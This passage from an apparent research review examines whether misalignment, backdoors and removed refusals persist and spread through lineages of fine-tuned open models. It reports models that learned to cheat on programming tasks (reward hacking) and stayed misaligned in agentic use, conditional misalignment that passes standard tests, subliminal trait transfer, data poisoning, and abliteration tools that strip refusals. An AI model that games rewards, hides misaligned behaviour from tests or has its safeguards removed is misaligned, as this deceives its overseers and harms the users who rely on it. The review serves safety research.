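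Giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour during training has a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version of Betley and colleagues' data in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed almost harmless. When the test questions also mentioned a class, 7.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

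Dubiński and colleagues summarise a realistic case in which far more misalignment remained after correction than in the other cases. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned as a result. Further safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering, up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained.

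The 70 per cent figure is the highest result from several tests, so it is not typical. It also doesn't show that the misalignment withstood training aimed at it, because the safety training consisted of chat and the misalignment survived in situations unlike chat. The same could happen in a lineage where one developer trains agents on tasks that reward cheating and later developers fine-tune only for conversation. The later models would pass conversational safety tests, but the misalignment would return when somebody used them as agents again.

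Stopping training early, before misalignment becomes visible, may also leave some misalignment in the model. Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the Qwen3 model did as badly as its fully trained, misaligned version.

Editing the weights directly has worked worst of all. Nadaf tried three times to remove the persona directions from misaligned models after training, and none of the attempts removed the misalignment. After one of these edits, a small push along the persona directions brought the misaligned behaviour back, just as the same push did in the unedited model. Deleting the directions from the model's activity while it answered removed only about a third of the misalignment. But very few developers edit weights this way. Nearly all of them use ordinary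 fine-tuning, which worked in the other experiments.

### Going back and forth

A lineage may go through good and bad training several times. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, imitated this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The result looked reassuring at first, because the model realigned within 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. If this held generally, one round of good training would protect a model against later bad data.

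Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. The protection had come from the length of the answers, or from something associated with it. Datasets in other subjects, such as medical advice, showed similar trends.

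The effect on the speed of realignment is less clear. Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, yet they also describe a trend of realignment soon after the correction. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long answers may provide more training than 40 short ones. This is a good reason to distrust exact counts such as "40 examples" or "35 updates", but a weaker reason to doubt realignment itself, because other teams achieved it with code, health advice and trivia, and with as many as 10,000 examples.

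In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. By misalignment they mean answering unsafe questions, so their experiment concerns lost refusals and not emergent misalignment. In each round, they first trained the model to prefer unsafe answers to refusals and then to prefer safe answers. Both kinds of training were less effective in every later round than in the first. The model gave fewer unsafe answers after misalignment training and more after realignment training. Its general ability also declined modestly.

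The loss of ability could explain why misalignment became less effective, since a weaker model writes less useful answers to dangerous questions, but it could not easily explain why realignment also became less effective. Zhang and colleagues expect both scores to level off after more rounds, which would leave the model somewhere in the middle. A model with a long history of conflicting training would then be harder to make either safe or unsafe. This evidence comes from one model and one training method, though. In the same study, Gemma 2 resisted most attempts to misalign it, and further safety training sometimes made it slightly less safe, so unnecessary correction can also do harm.

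For misalignment to accumulate through repeated cycles, it would have to become harder to remove while aligned behaviour stayed as fragile as before. This did not happen in either experiment.

### Resistance to training is not resistance to noise

All these experiments measure the effects of further training, whereas survival of the flattest concerns how well a trait withstands random changes. A trait can withstand one well and the other poorly.

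Aligned behaviour may be an example. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a connected region of weights around an aligned model within which the model stays safe. Researchers measured its size by moving the weights in 100 random directions and averaging how far the model stayed from complete failure. Safety holds up well inside the basin but collapses abruptly at the boundary. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites the finding that random changes inside the basin leave safety intact, while fine-tuning moves the weights out of it. A model can therefore tolerate a good deal of random noise in its weights and still lose its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

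The tolerance has limits. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that noise in the weights or quantisation can be enough to weaken safety behaviour. Quantisation is probably the closest thing to random mutation that models routinely undergo, because its rounding errors aren't directed at any behaviour.

Nadaf made the nearest measurement for emergent misalignment, moving the weights of the original Qwen model along the persona directions and recording how quickly its error grew. None of these directions was flat, and the error curved upwards about seven times as sharply as along random directions. This counts against the idea that misalignment spreads because the model can drift towards it without its error growing. But the measurement started from an aligned model, so it doesn't show how much noise a misaligned one could tolerate. Applying the biological result would require measuring a basin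 around an emergently misaligned model and comparing it with the safety basin of the same model before the harmful training. Even then, the comparison would predict the effects of quantisation better than those of fine-tuning.

### Which is easier to overwrite?

Open misalignment, the kind that standard questions reveal, is no harder to train away than aligned behaviour and may be easier. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on about 1,000 examples of insecure code before it became measurably misaligned, whereas GPT-4o needed about 140 good examples to recover. These counts come from different models and training conditions, and answer length may distort them, so comparing them is weak evidence. The kind of data required matters more. Training causes broad misalignment only when a large share of the examples are harmful, while good answers on almost any subject remove it.

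In the two-state chain, this makes the chance of becoming misaligned, *a*, small and the chance of recovering, *b*, large. If 1 per cent of aligned models became openly misaligned in each round and 90 per cent of misaligned ones recovered, the misaligned share would settle at about 1.1 per cent. In the earlier example, misaligned models eventually made up 83 per cent of the population because recovery was only one-fifth as likely as becoming misaligned.

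Representing conditional misalignment requires a third state. Suppose that half of the models that recover become fully aligned and half become conditionally misaligned. Suppose also that only 5 per cent of the conditionally misaligned models become aligned in each later round. The population would then settle at 90 per cent aligned, 1 per cent openly misaligned and 9 per cent conditionally misaligned. Nine in ten of the misaligned models would pass a standard test. If 50 per cent of the conditionally misaligned models became aligned in each round, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the population.

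The outcome therefore depends mainly on how long conditional misalignment lasts, but existing experiments measure it after only one stage of corrective training. Dubiński and colleagues found that more good data reduced it, which suggests that it would fade in a lineage with varied training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results with agents suggest that it could last much longer if later training never covers the situations in which it appears.

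## Do traits persist when models are trained on other models' outputs?

A model (the student) can acquire a disposition by training on text written by another model (the teacher), even if no weights are copied between them. Filtering out text that openly expresses an unwanted disposition doesn't always prevent this. In an effect called subliminal learning, the student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait.

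### Traits hidden in numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, kept 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. Before fine-tuning, this copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that had not been given a favourite animal did not have this effect.

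Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic version, the student trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school maths problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and anything that hinted at misalignment, but about 8 per cent of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

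The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but they reportedly share their initial weights. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training the model on them, did not transfer the preferences.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. On any text, their outputs now differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives each output's sensitivity to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of this movement with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative, so the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues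 prove a more general version, but their result covers only a single small step and doesn't determine how far a student will move over thousands.

Teacher and student may not need to start from identical weights. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that a small image classifier could learn from a teacher with different starting weights if their output layers were compatible. There is also weak evidence that traits can pass between models that were fine-tuned differently. In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), Vir and Bhatnagar first trained a GPT-2 model to correct users' false statements. After further training on about 250 number sequences from a related, sycophantic model, it agreed with false statements about 94 per cent of the time. However, GPT-2 is a very small, old model, and the researchers scored its answers with a program that compares sentences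 for similarity. If the result holds for larger models, any member of a model family could pass traits to any other.

### Does it depend on low-rank training?

In open models, subliminal learning seems to depend on low-rank adapters, small additions to a model's weights that many developers train instead of the full model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the adapter's rank, which determines its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

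Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 12.9 per cent without it. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapter settings and context.

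Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all the weights, but explain this differently. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Telling a teacher that it loves cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs acquires a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. When the team trained all the weights, vectors could still pass to the student, but more weakly and less consistently.

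The disagreement is about whether training low-rank adapters creates the effect or strengthens a more general one. Cloud and colleagues' results are the strongest, but they can't settle this because they come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. Either way, in families of open models, adapter training often damages refusals less than training all the weights does, but it is also the setting in which models pass on hidden traits most readily.

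The steering-vector account also helps predict which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for sixteen animals and found that a preference generally transferred more strongly if a steering vector could produce it in the untrained model. In Qwen, steering had no effect for four animals, and preferences for those four did not transfer at all. Broad misalignment should therefore spread fairly easily, since Nadaf produced it in a Qwen model by adding a few persona directions. A backdoor should spread less easily, because a constant steering vector can't reproduce behaviour that appears only with a trigger. None of these experiments tested a backdoor, but if the prediction is right, the dispositions that spread best through unrelated data are among the easiest to train away.

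### Ten generations of owls

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait survives repeated transfer. The researchers made three teachers by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 example answers about owls. Each teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that passed a numbers-only filter. That copy then produced the numbers for the next generation, and so on to the tenth, with no model after the teachers trained on text about owls.

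The researchers asked every model 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. None of the original model's 300 answers did.

They recorded how fine-tuning had shifted each teacher's internal activity. They then measured how far the models in each lineage had moved in the direction shared by the other two lineages' teachers.

| Measure | Teachers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
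|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl (%) | 100 | 55.6 | 21.1 |
| Same, without the system prompt (%) | 80 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Internal measure (% of teacher's value) | 100 | 71 to 80 | 57 |

The largest loss came at the first step, where the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Models then kept an average of 86 per cent of their parent's owl rate (the share of answers mentioning owls) per generation from generation one to five, and 93 per cent from five to ten. If retention had stayed at 86 per cent, the owl rate would have been only about 14 per cent at generation ten. Extrapolating a constant retention rate from the first few generations could therefore make a trait look less durable than it is.

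Ten generations are too few to show where the decline in owl rates ends. A curve that falls to zero, dropping below 4 per cent by generation thirty, fits the rates fairly well. One that levels off at 23 per cent fits slightly better, but Vo and colleagues treat the idea that the rate levels off permanently only as a hypothesis.

These lineages were also favourable cases, because the team chose two of the three for the high share of their teachers' number answers that passed the filter. The team had made eight teachers by the same recipe, and all of them mentioned owls in every test answer, but their pass rates ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The teacher with the lowest rate mostly wrote text when asked for numbers, which left only 444 usable examples, and its descendants did not acquire the trait. When the team cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, the first student's owl rate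 fell from 36.7 to 3.9 per cent on a separate set of questions. So a filter that can't detect a trait can still block it by leaving too little data for the student to learn from.

### Present inside, absent from the answers

All the students in these lineages trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed that prompt, the generation-ten models mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The shift was about 30 per cent of its usual size.

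A shift in that direction does not prove that the trait persists, because the lineage that never acquired the owl preference also had one when the default prompt was present. To test the shift's effect, Vo and colleagues measured the difference in internal activity between each generation-ten student and the original model, using the default prompt, and added it to the original model as it answered without the prompt. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, but in none when the difference came from the lineage that failed to acquire the preference or from one that had never had a teacher that preferred owls.

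The students had therefore acquired an internal change that could cause the behaviour. But the researchers had to add a push almost as large as the model's own activity at that point in the network. They also measured the change with the prompt present, so the test doesn't show that the students were close to mentioning owls without the prompt.

The pattern resembles the conditional misalignment that can remain after a single model is realigned. A developer who tested only without the usual system prompt would conclude that the trait was gone, but it would return for any user who kept that prompt. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a lineage can keep passing on a trait after its models stop showing it.

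Harmful dispositions could persist differently from a fondness for owls, because developers may train against them or discard models that have them. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of adapter, and its training data consisted entirely of numbers generated by the previous generation. A developer would usually mix in other data, which might dilute the trait or hide it.

### When the outputs show the trait openly

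Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied the more common case, where the training text is not filtered down to numbers and can express the trait directly. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a misaligned tendency to give bad advice, then trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the model first trained to have it.

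With SFT, where each cycle began from a fresh copy of the initial model, traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, the "bliss" trait, a gushing mystical tone, persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on accidental details. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Ten reruns of the later cycles of the 24-example case, each with a new random seed, did not reproduce the growth. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten such reruns, but in none when the first model was also retrained.

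Training on free-form documents, which is closer to pretraining on web text, gave a similar result. In 270 trials with misalignment, bliss and pessimism about NVIDIA stock, Roe and colleagues found amplification in only 12. In one model, misalignment grew when each generation trained on 30 documents but not when it trained on 50.

Amplification also tended to ruin the model. Some of the most superstitious models answered with little except lucky emojis. Developers would be unlikely to build on such a model, which limits how far traits amplified this way could spread.

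Continual preference training, by contrast, made the traits grow under a wide range of settings, often until they reached an extreme. In each cycle, the researchers trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to those of the initial model, then carried its weights into the next cycle. Sentences became much shorter, but the answers usually remained fairly coherent.

This training favours a trait more strongly as the latest model shows it more often. Suppose the latest model, which supplies the preferred answers, shows a trait in 30 per cent of its answers, and the initial model, which supplies the rejected ones, shows it in 10 per cent. If the answers are independent, the trait appears only in the preferred answer in 27 per cent of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 7 per cent, so training favours the trait about four times as often as it opposes it. Once the latest model shows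 the trait in 60 per cent of its answers, the figures are 54 and 4 per cent, and the ratio is more than thirteen to one.

Most of the growth disappeared when the researchers restarted each cycle from the initial model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. The danger is greatest for a company that keeps updating one model on user feedback, especially for traits that users reward, such as flattery. A trait can grow this way without resisting training, because the training reinforces it.

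Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so their results may not carry over to the training of the largest models. The sensitivity of SFT to small changes is still reassuring, because trait growth that depends on two extra examples is unlikely to continue through many independent rounds of training.

### Drift and the supply of real data

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of why traits fade when models train on one another's outputs. In the simplest version, a model is a list of items, such as facts, skills or ways of behaving, each with a probability of appearing in an output. A child model trains on n outputs drawn at random from its parent, and each item's frequency in that sample becomes its probability in the child. Population geneticists use the same process to describe genetic drift,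 in which gene variants disappear by chance because each generation is a finite sample of the one before.

Diversity, H, is the probability that two random outputs show different items. Two outputs of the child trace back to the same training example with probability 1/n, so on average diversity shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each generation:

H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t.

If H_0 is 0.9 and each generation trains on 200 outputs, diversity after 100 generations is 0.9 × 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.55.

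With larger samples, overall diversity falls very slowly, but rare behaviours can still disappear. Suppose that each generation trains on 10,000 outputs and that a behaviour appears in one output in 10,000. Over ten generations, diversity falls by only 0.1 per cent. But there is a 37 per cent chance that the rare behaviour is missing from the first sample, and about an 84 per cent chance that it disappears within ten generations. In the simple model, it can't return unless it is reintroduced from another source.

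Adding fresh real examples in each generation can prevent the loss of diversity, and the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. If each generation receives m real examples, and these are a small minority of the training set, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 per cent, whether there are a thousand other examples or a million.

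Protecting one rare behaviour takes far more real data. If the behaviour has frequency p in real data, m real examples will include it with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). When p is one in 10,000, 10,000 real examples per generation include it only 63 per cent of the time. Real data help much more when they are targeted. In one of Gilestro's simulations, real data concentrated on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7 per cent.

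The same rule can work against safety. Gilestro notes that about 250 poisoned documents can install a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones train on far more text.

Trained networks follow the drift model only roughly. An image generator trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations, but kept all thirty when about 10 per cent of its data were real. It lost rare kinds faster than the drift model predicts because it produced the common ones too often. Other networks lost rare kinds more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen.

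Drift generally favours neither good nor misaligned behaviour. If the parent's outputs were mostly answers to everyday requests, they would contain few refusals, so refusing would be among the first behaviours lost. They would contain no examples of a backdoor whose trigger never occurs, so rarely triggered misaligned dispositions would be especially likely to disappear.

Gilestro's drift model describes capabilities and diversity, not values, and subliminal learning shows where it fails to extend to values. The number sequences never mentioned owls, so if a preference for owls were a single item that is either copied or lost, it would have vanished after one generation. It lasted ten generations because it had also slightly changed the numbers. Drift is probably a better guide to dispositions that are passed on only through examples that openly show them than to those that affect everything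 a model writes.

### Inheritance through data and through weights

A chain of fine-tunes differs from most of these experiments because each model starts with its parent's weights. A disposition, even a rare one, therefore begins each round as strong as it was in the parent and weakens only if the new training counteracts it. The drift formula doesn't apply to refusals or backdoors inherited in this way. The decline from 100 to 21 per cent in the owl lineages also can't be used to estimate how fast a trait fades in such a chain. Each student in those lineages started without the trait and had to learn it, but none received unrelated training that might have removed it.

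In one of Gilestro's experiments, language models did inherit weights. Each of six generations in a lineage learned a new skill by further training its parent's adapter. When each round's 300 new examples came with 150 examples of earlier skills, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 85 to 88 per cent. Inheritance through weights, with regular practice, can therefore preserve a behaviour almost perfectly. But developers seldom include examples of a disposition they don't know about, so such practice protects deliberately maintained behaviour more than hidden misalignment.

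Merging models by averaging their weights weakens a disposition that only one of them has. If one of four merged models has the disposition, the average contains only a quarter of the weight change that produced it. Some of the disposition may survive, but it may be too weak to show in the merged model's behaviour.

Continual preference training is the closest of Roe and colleagues' experiments to a chain of fine-tunes, because each round starts from the previous round's weights. But every round pushed the model in the same direction, so the experiment resembles one company updating its own product more than a series of unrelated developers fine-tuning in turn, whose data may have nothing in common.

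Subliminal learning applies most directly to populations of models. Derivative models often share a base model, many developers use adapters, and training on a related model's outputs can give a model a disposition it never had. If this happens often enough, more models can gain the disposition than lose it.

Suppose that carriers keep a disposition with probability 0.9 per round. Suppose also that a fraction c of clean models train on the outputs of a randomly chosen relative, and that half of those whose teacher is a carrier acquire the disposition. If m is the share of carriers and all models have equally many derivatives, the share after one round is

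0.9m + 0.5c(1 − m)m.

While carriers are rare, their share grows only if 0.9 + 0.5c is greater than 1, where c is the share of clean models that learn from relatives in each round. This means c must be above 20 per cent. If it were 30 per cent, carriers would eventually make up a third of the family, and if it were 10 per cent, the disposition would die out.

These numbers are invented, and half is a high estimate for the share of students that acquire the disposition. In the owl lineages, the trait was weaker after ten transfers than after one, so a model that acquired it at the end of a long chain would probably pass it on less effectively than the original carrier.

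## What is known about real populations of derivative models?

Most published fine-tunes are trained directly from the original model in their family, so a disposition that survives training better than another has few rounds in which to become more common. Public records provide fairly good evidence of this ancestry but much less about behaviour, because researchers have tested only a few ordinary derivatives for safety and apparently have not tracked any disposition through a real family over time.

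### Wide, shallow family trees

Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent and whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags. Among 1.86 million models they found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. Each fine-tune in these trees has only one parent, so chains of the same length all end in different models, and subtracting each count from the one before it gives the number of fine-tunes at each depth.

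| Steps from the root | Fine-tunes | Share (%) | Saboteurs per refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,150 | 78.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 29,957 | 15.7 | 2.25 |
| 3 or more | 10,965 | 5.7 | 3.4 or more |

The last column uses the invented retention rates from earlier, 0.9 for sabotage and 0.6 for refusals. If the deepest group is counted as exactly three steps from the root, 88 per cent of all these fine-tunes would still sabotage and 54 per cent would still refuse, a ratio of 1.62. The ratio would be 1.5 after one round of training and 58 after ten. Real differences in retention therefore have few rounds of training in which to compound.

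Real lineages are probably longer than the recorded ones, since naming a parent is optional and some intermediate models stay private. But even if every recorded step were really two, the ratio would rise only to about 2.5. Some recorded steps may also be a company's own conversion of a pretrained model into a chat model, which usually adds refusals. Although most lineages are short, some families reach nearly 40 generations when the count includes adapters, merges and quantised copies.

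The trees are also very wide. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes that share a parent, so the average fine-tune has roughly 1,250 siblings. A disposition in one heavily used parent could reach more models in one generation than a durable disposition in an obscure parent would reach in ten.

Some of these models could not have the dispositions at issue. For example, the model with the most recorded children, FLUX.1-dev, is an image generator. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that text generators accounted for about a fifth of 2025 downloads among the site's most downloaded models.

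The site has grown quickly since these studies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. The number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March, or over 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's August report put the figure at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more each day. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000.

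### Mutation and drift

Laufer and colleagues call any change in a recorded trait between a parent model and its child a mutation. Licences mutate on 15 per cent of parent-child links, and tasks, such as translation or text generation, mutate on 23 per cent. Because a model can list several languages, they measure language mutation as the share of the languages listed by parent or child that only one of them lists.

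Drift here means that changes in one direction are more common than changes back, unlike genetic drift, which is random. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, and a single ordering of the twenty most common licences matches the direction of 84 per cent of the changes. Languages drift towards English. Descriptions become shorter, with the average parent's about twice as long as its child's.

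These traits are labels, and a developer can change a licence without changing the weights, so we can't use their mutation rates to estimate how often refusals disappear. But the licence changes show that developers drop inherited restrictions even when they have agreed to keep them. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on with any derivative. When developers change the licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often choose one of two common licences without these restrictions.

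### How safe are published fine-tunes?

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured the safety of real derivative models. They began with a January 2026 census of language models with one to two billion parameters, collecting 2,688 derivatives of four popular base models. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298 with relevant descriptions. According to an AI judge, 1,060 of the descriptions explained the training method, 362 named the dataset and 147 mentioned safety, which could include saying that the developer had removed it.

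Han and Takahashi hand-picked a varied set of the better-documented models, including some that developers had made unsafe on purpose. They gave each model 15 public tests and had three AI judges vote on the answers. The table shows how many points out of 100 each derivative lost compared with the official chat model of its family (negative numbers are gains).

| Derivative | Purpose or training | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
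|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | 14.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 5.7 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | 3.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
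| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | −6.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | 13.5 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Harmful training data | 2.7 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Screening conversations | −0.5 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | −18.5 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

The seven Llama derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points of safety, and the four Qwen derivatives gained 0.7. Han and Takahashi report a loss of 4.9 points for Llama because they also count the pretrained model, which is not a derivative of the chat model.

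The erosion was probably even smaller than 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi measured the distance between one layer of each model's weights and the same layer in the official chat model. It was 18.3 per cent for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, the same as for the pretrained Llama model, and at most 3.8 per cent for the other five. Developers most likely made those first two models from the pretrained model, in which case the two never had the chat model's safety training. The other five lost an average of only 0.9 points.

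None of the losses is nearly as large as the collapse that training all of a model's weights on harmless data can cause in lab experiments. Published models may have had gentler training, but the site's tags are not a reliable way to check. For example, developers trained code-instruct and Sushi-Coder with low-rank adapters, but the site lists both as full fine-tunes.

General ability fell by about nine points on average in both families, more than safety did. All four Qwen derivatives also became less willing to answer harmless requests. Of the four, Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained the most in safety but also had the largest drop in willingness to answer harmless requests, so it may simply refuse more requests of every kind.

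The test may have understated the damage, because every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests and a derivative could do worse without it. The prompt might explain why the model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, although the removal may also have been ineffective. The judges are another source of error. When Han and Takahashi tested the same models with an added safety patch, all three judges agreed on only about 22 per cent of the answers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The models were also hand-picked, so the results cannot show what share of all fine-tunes have become less safe.

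A model's description can't replace testing. The description of Aegis-SFT-DPO mentions content safety, but the model lost 14.2 points. Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2 points, though its description has no safety note.

These safety tests, like the laboratory experiments on refusals, measure only whether models comply with harmful requests, so the audit provides no evidence about whether misaligned dispositions survive better.

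### Refusals removed on purpose

Many developers deliberately remove refusals from models. One common method, abliteration, finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original models made with this and similar methods, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Together they made up about half a per cent of the models on the site.

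Developers uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a tool called Heretic made abliteration possible with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. Including copies, they uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month in early 2026. The whole site grew by roughly 75,000 models a month that year, so a little over 1 per cent of new models were uncensored, about twice the share among existing models.

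This is the best available evidence that a safety-related trait has become more common in a real population. But the figures come from keyword searches and a single AI classifier, and 10a Labs did not measure the classifier's accuracy. The searches are also more likely to miss models whose developers don't advertise the lack of refusals, so the true number could be higher.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety training and gave unsafe requests to 20 representative models. According to 10a Labs, uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of these requests, so even deliberate removal leaves some refusals. Sokhansanj found that the effect of altering safety training did not depend on a model's size.

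The number of uncensored models is growing because people want them and a new tool makes them easy to produce, so the increase does not show that missing refusals are hard to restore. If misalignment means complying with harmful requests, this demand and the new tool raise *a*, the chance of becoming misaligned in the two-state chain. Accidental erosion of refusals also raises *a*, but a keyword search would miss most of it because developers who cause it have no reason to advertise it.

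### What developers copy

Uncensored originals have an average of 2.4 compressed (quantised) copies each, which let people run the model on ordinary computers. These copies keep a model available if its original disappears. Laufer and colleagues found that quantised models are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants of their own, so the copies add little to the depth of a lineage.

The number of copies varies greatly by producer. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average about two each. The huihui-ai name may attract copiers, but so may the account's choice of base models, and 10a Labs does not separate the two effects.

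Convenience affects which models people build on. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and a permissive licence. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, an account that publishes other companies' models in forms ready for fine-tuning. Of 1,643 applications that use uncensored models, 30 per cent rely on the Dolphin family. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's availability in Ollama, a popular service for downloading and running models.

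Downloads are a weaker sign of which models developers build on. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2026 dated from 2022, and none dated from 2026. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody meaningfully uses. None of these studies tests whether better benchmark scores lead to more derivatives.

There is direct evidence that one disposition, the lack of refusals, affects copying. The account Triangle104, which made 936 compressed copies, selected models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Another large copier, RichardErkhov, converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and copied uncensored ones only incidentally. Researchers would have to compare uncensored models with otherwise similar ones that still refuse to tell whether the lack of refusals gives a model more derivatives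 overall. No study so far has made this comparison or linked copying to dispositions that users cannot see.

### New base models interrupt lineages

When a company trains a new base model from scratch, the model inherits no weights from older families. If developers then switch to it, the old lineages stop growing, and any dispositions they carry stop spreading. Such switches can be fast. Chinese base models accounted for 1 per cent of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

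Old model families can stay in use after this burst of attention. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025. A new model may also be built on an older one. According to The AI Wire, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese ones.

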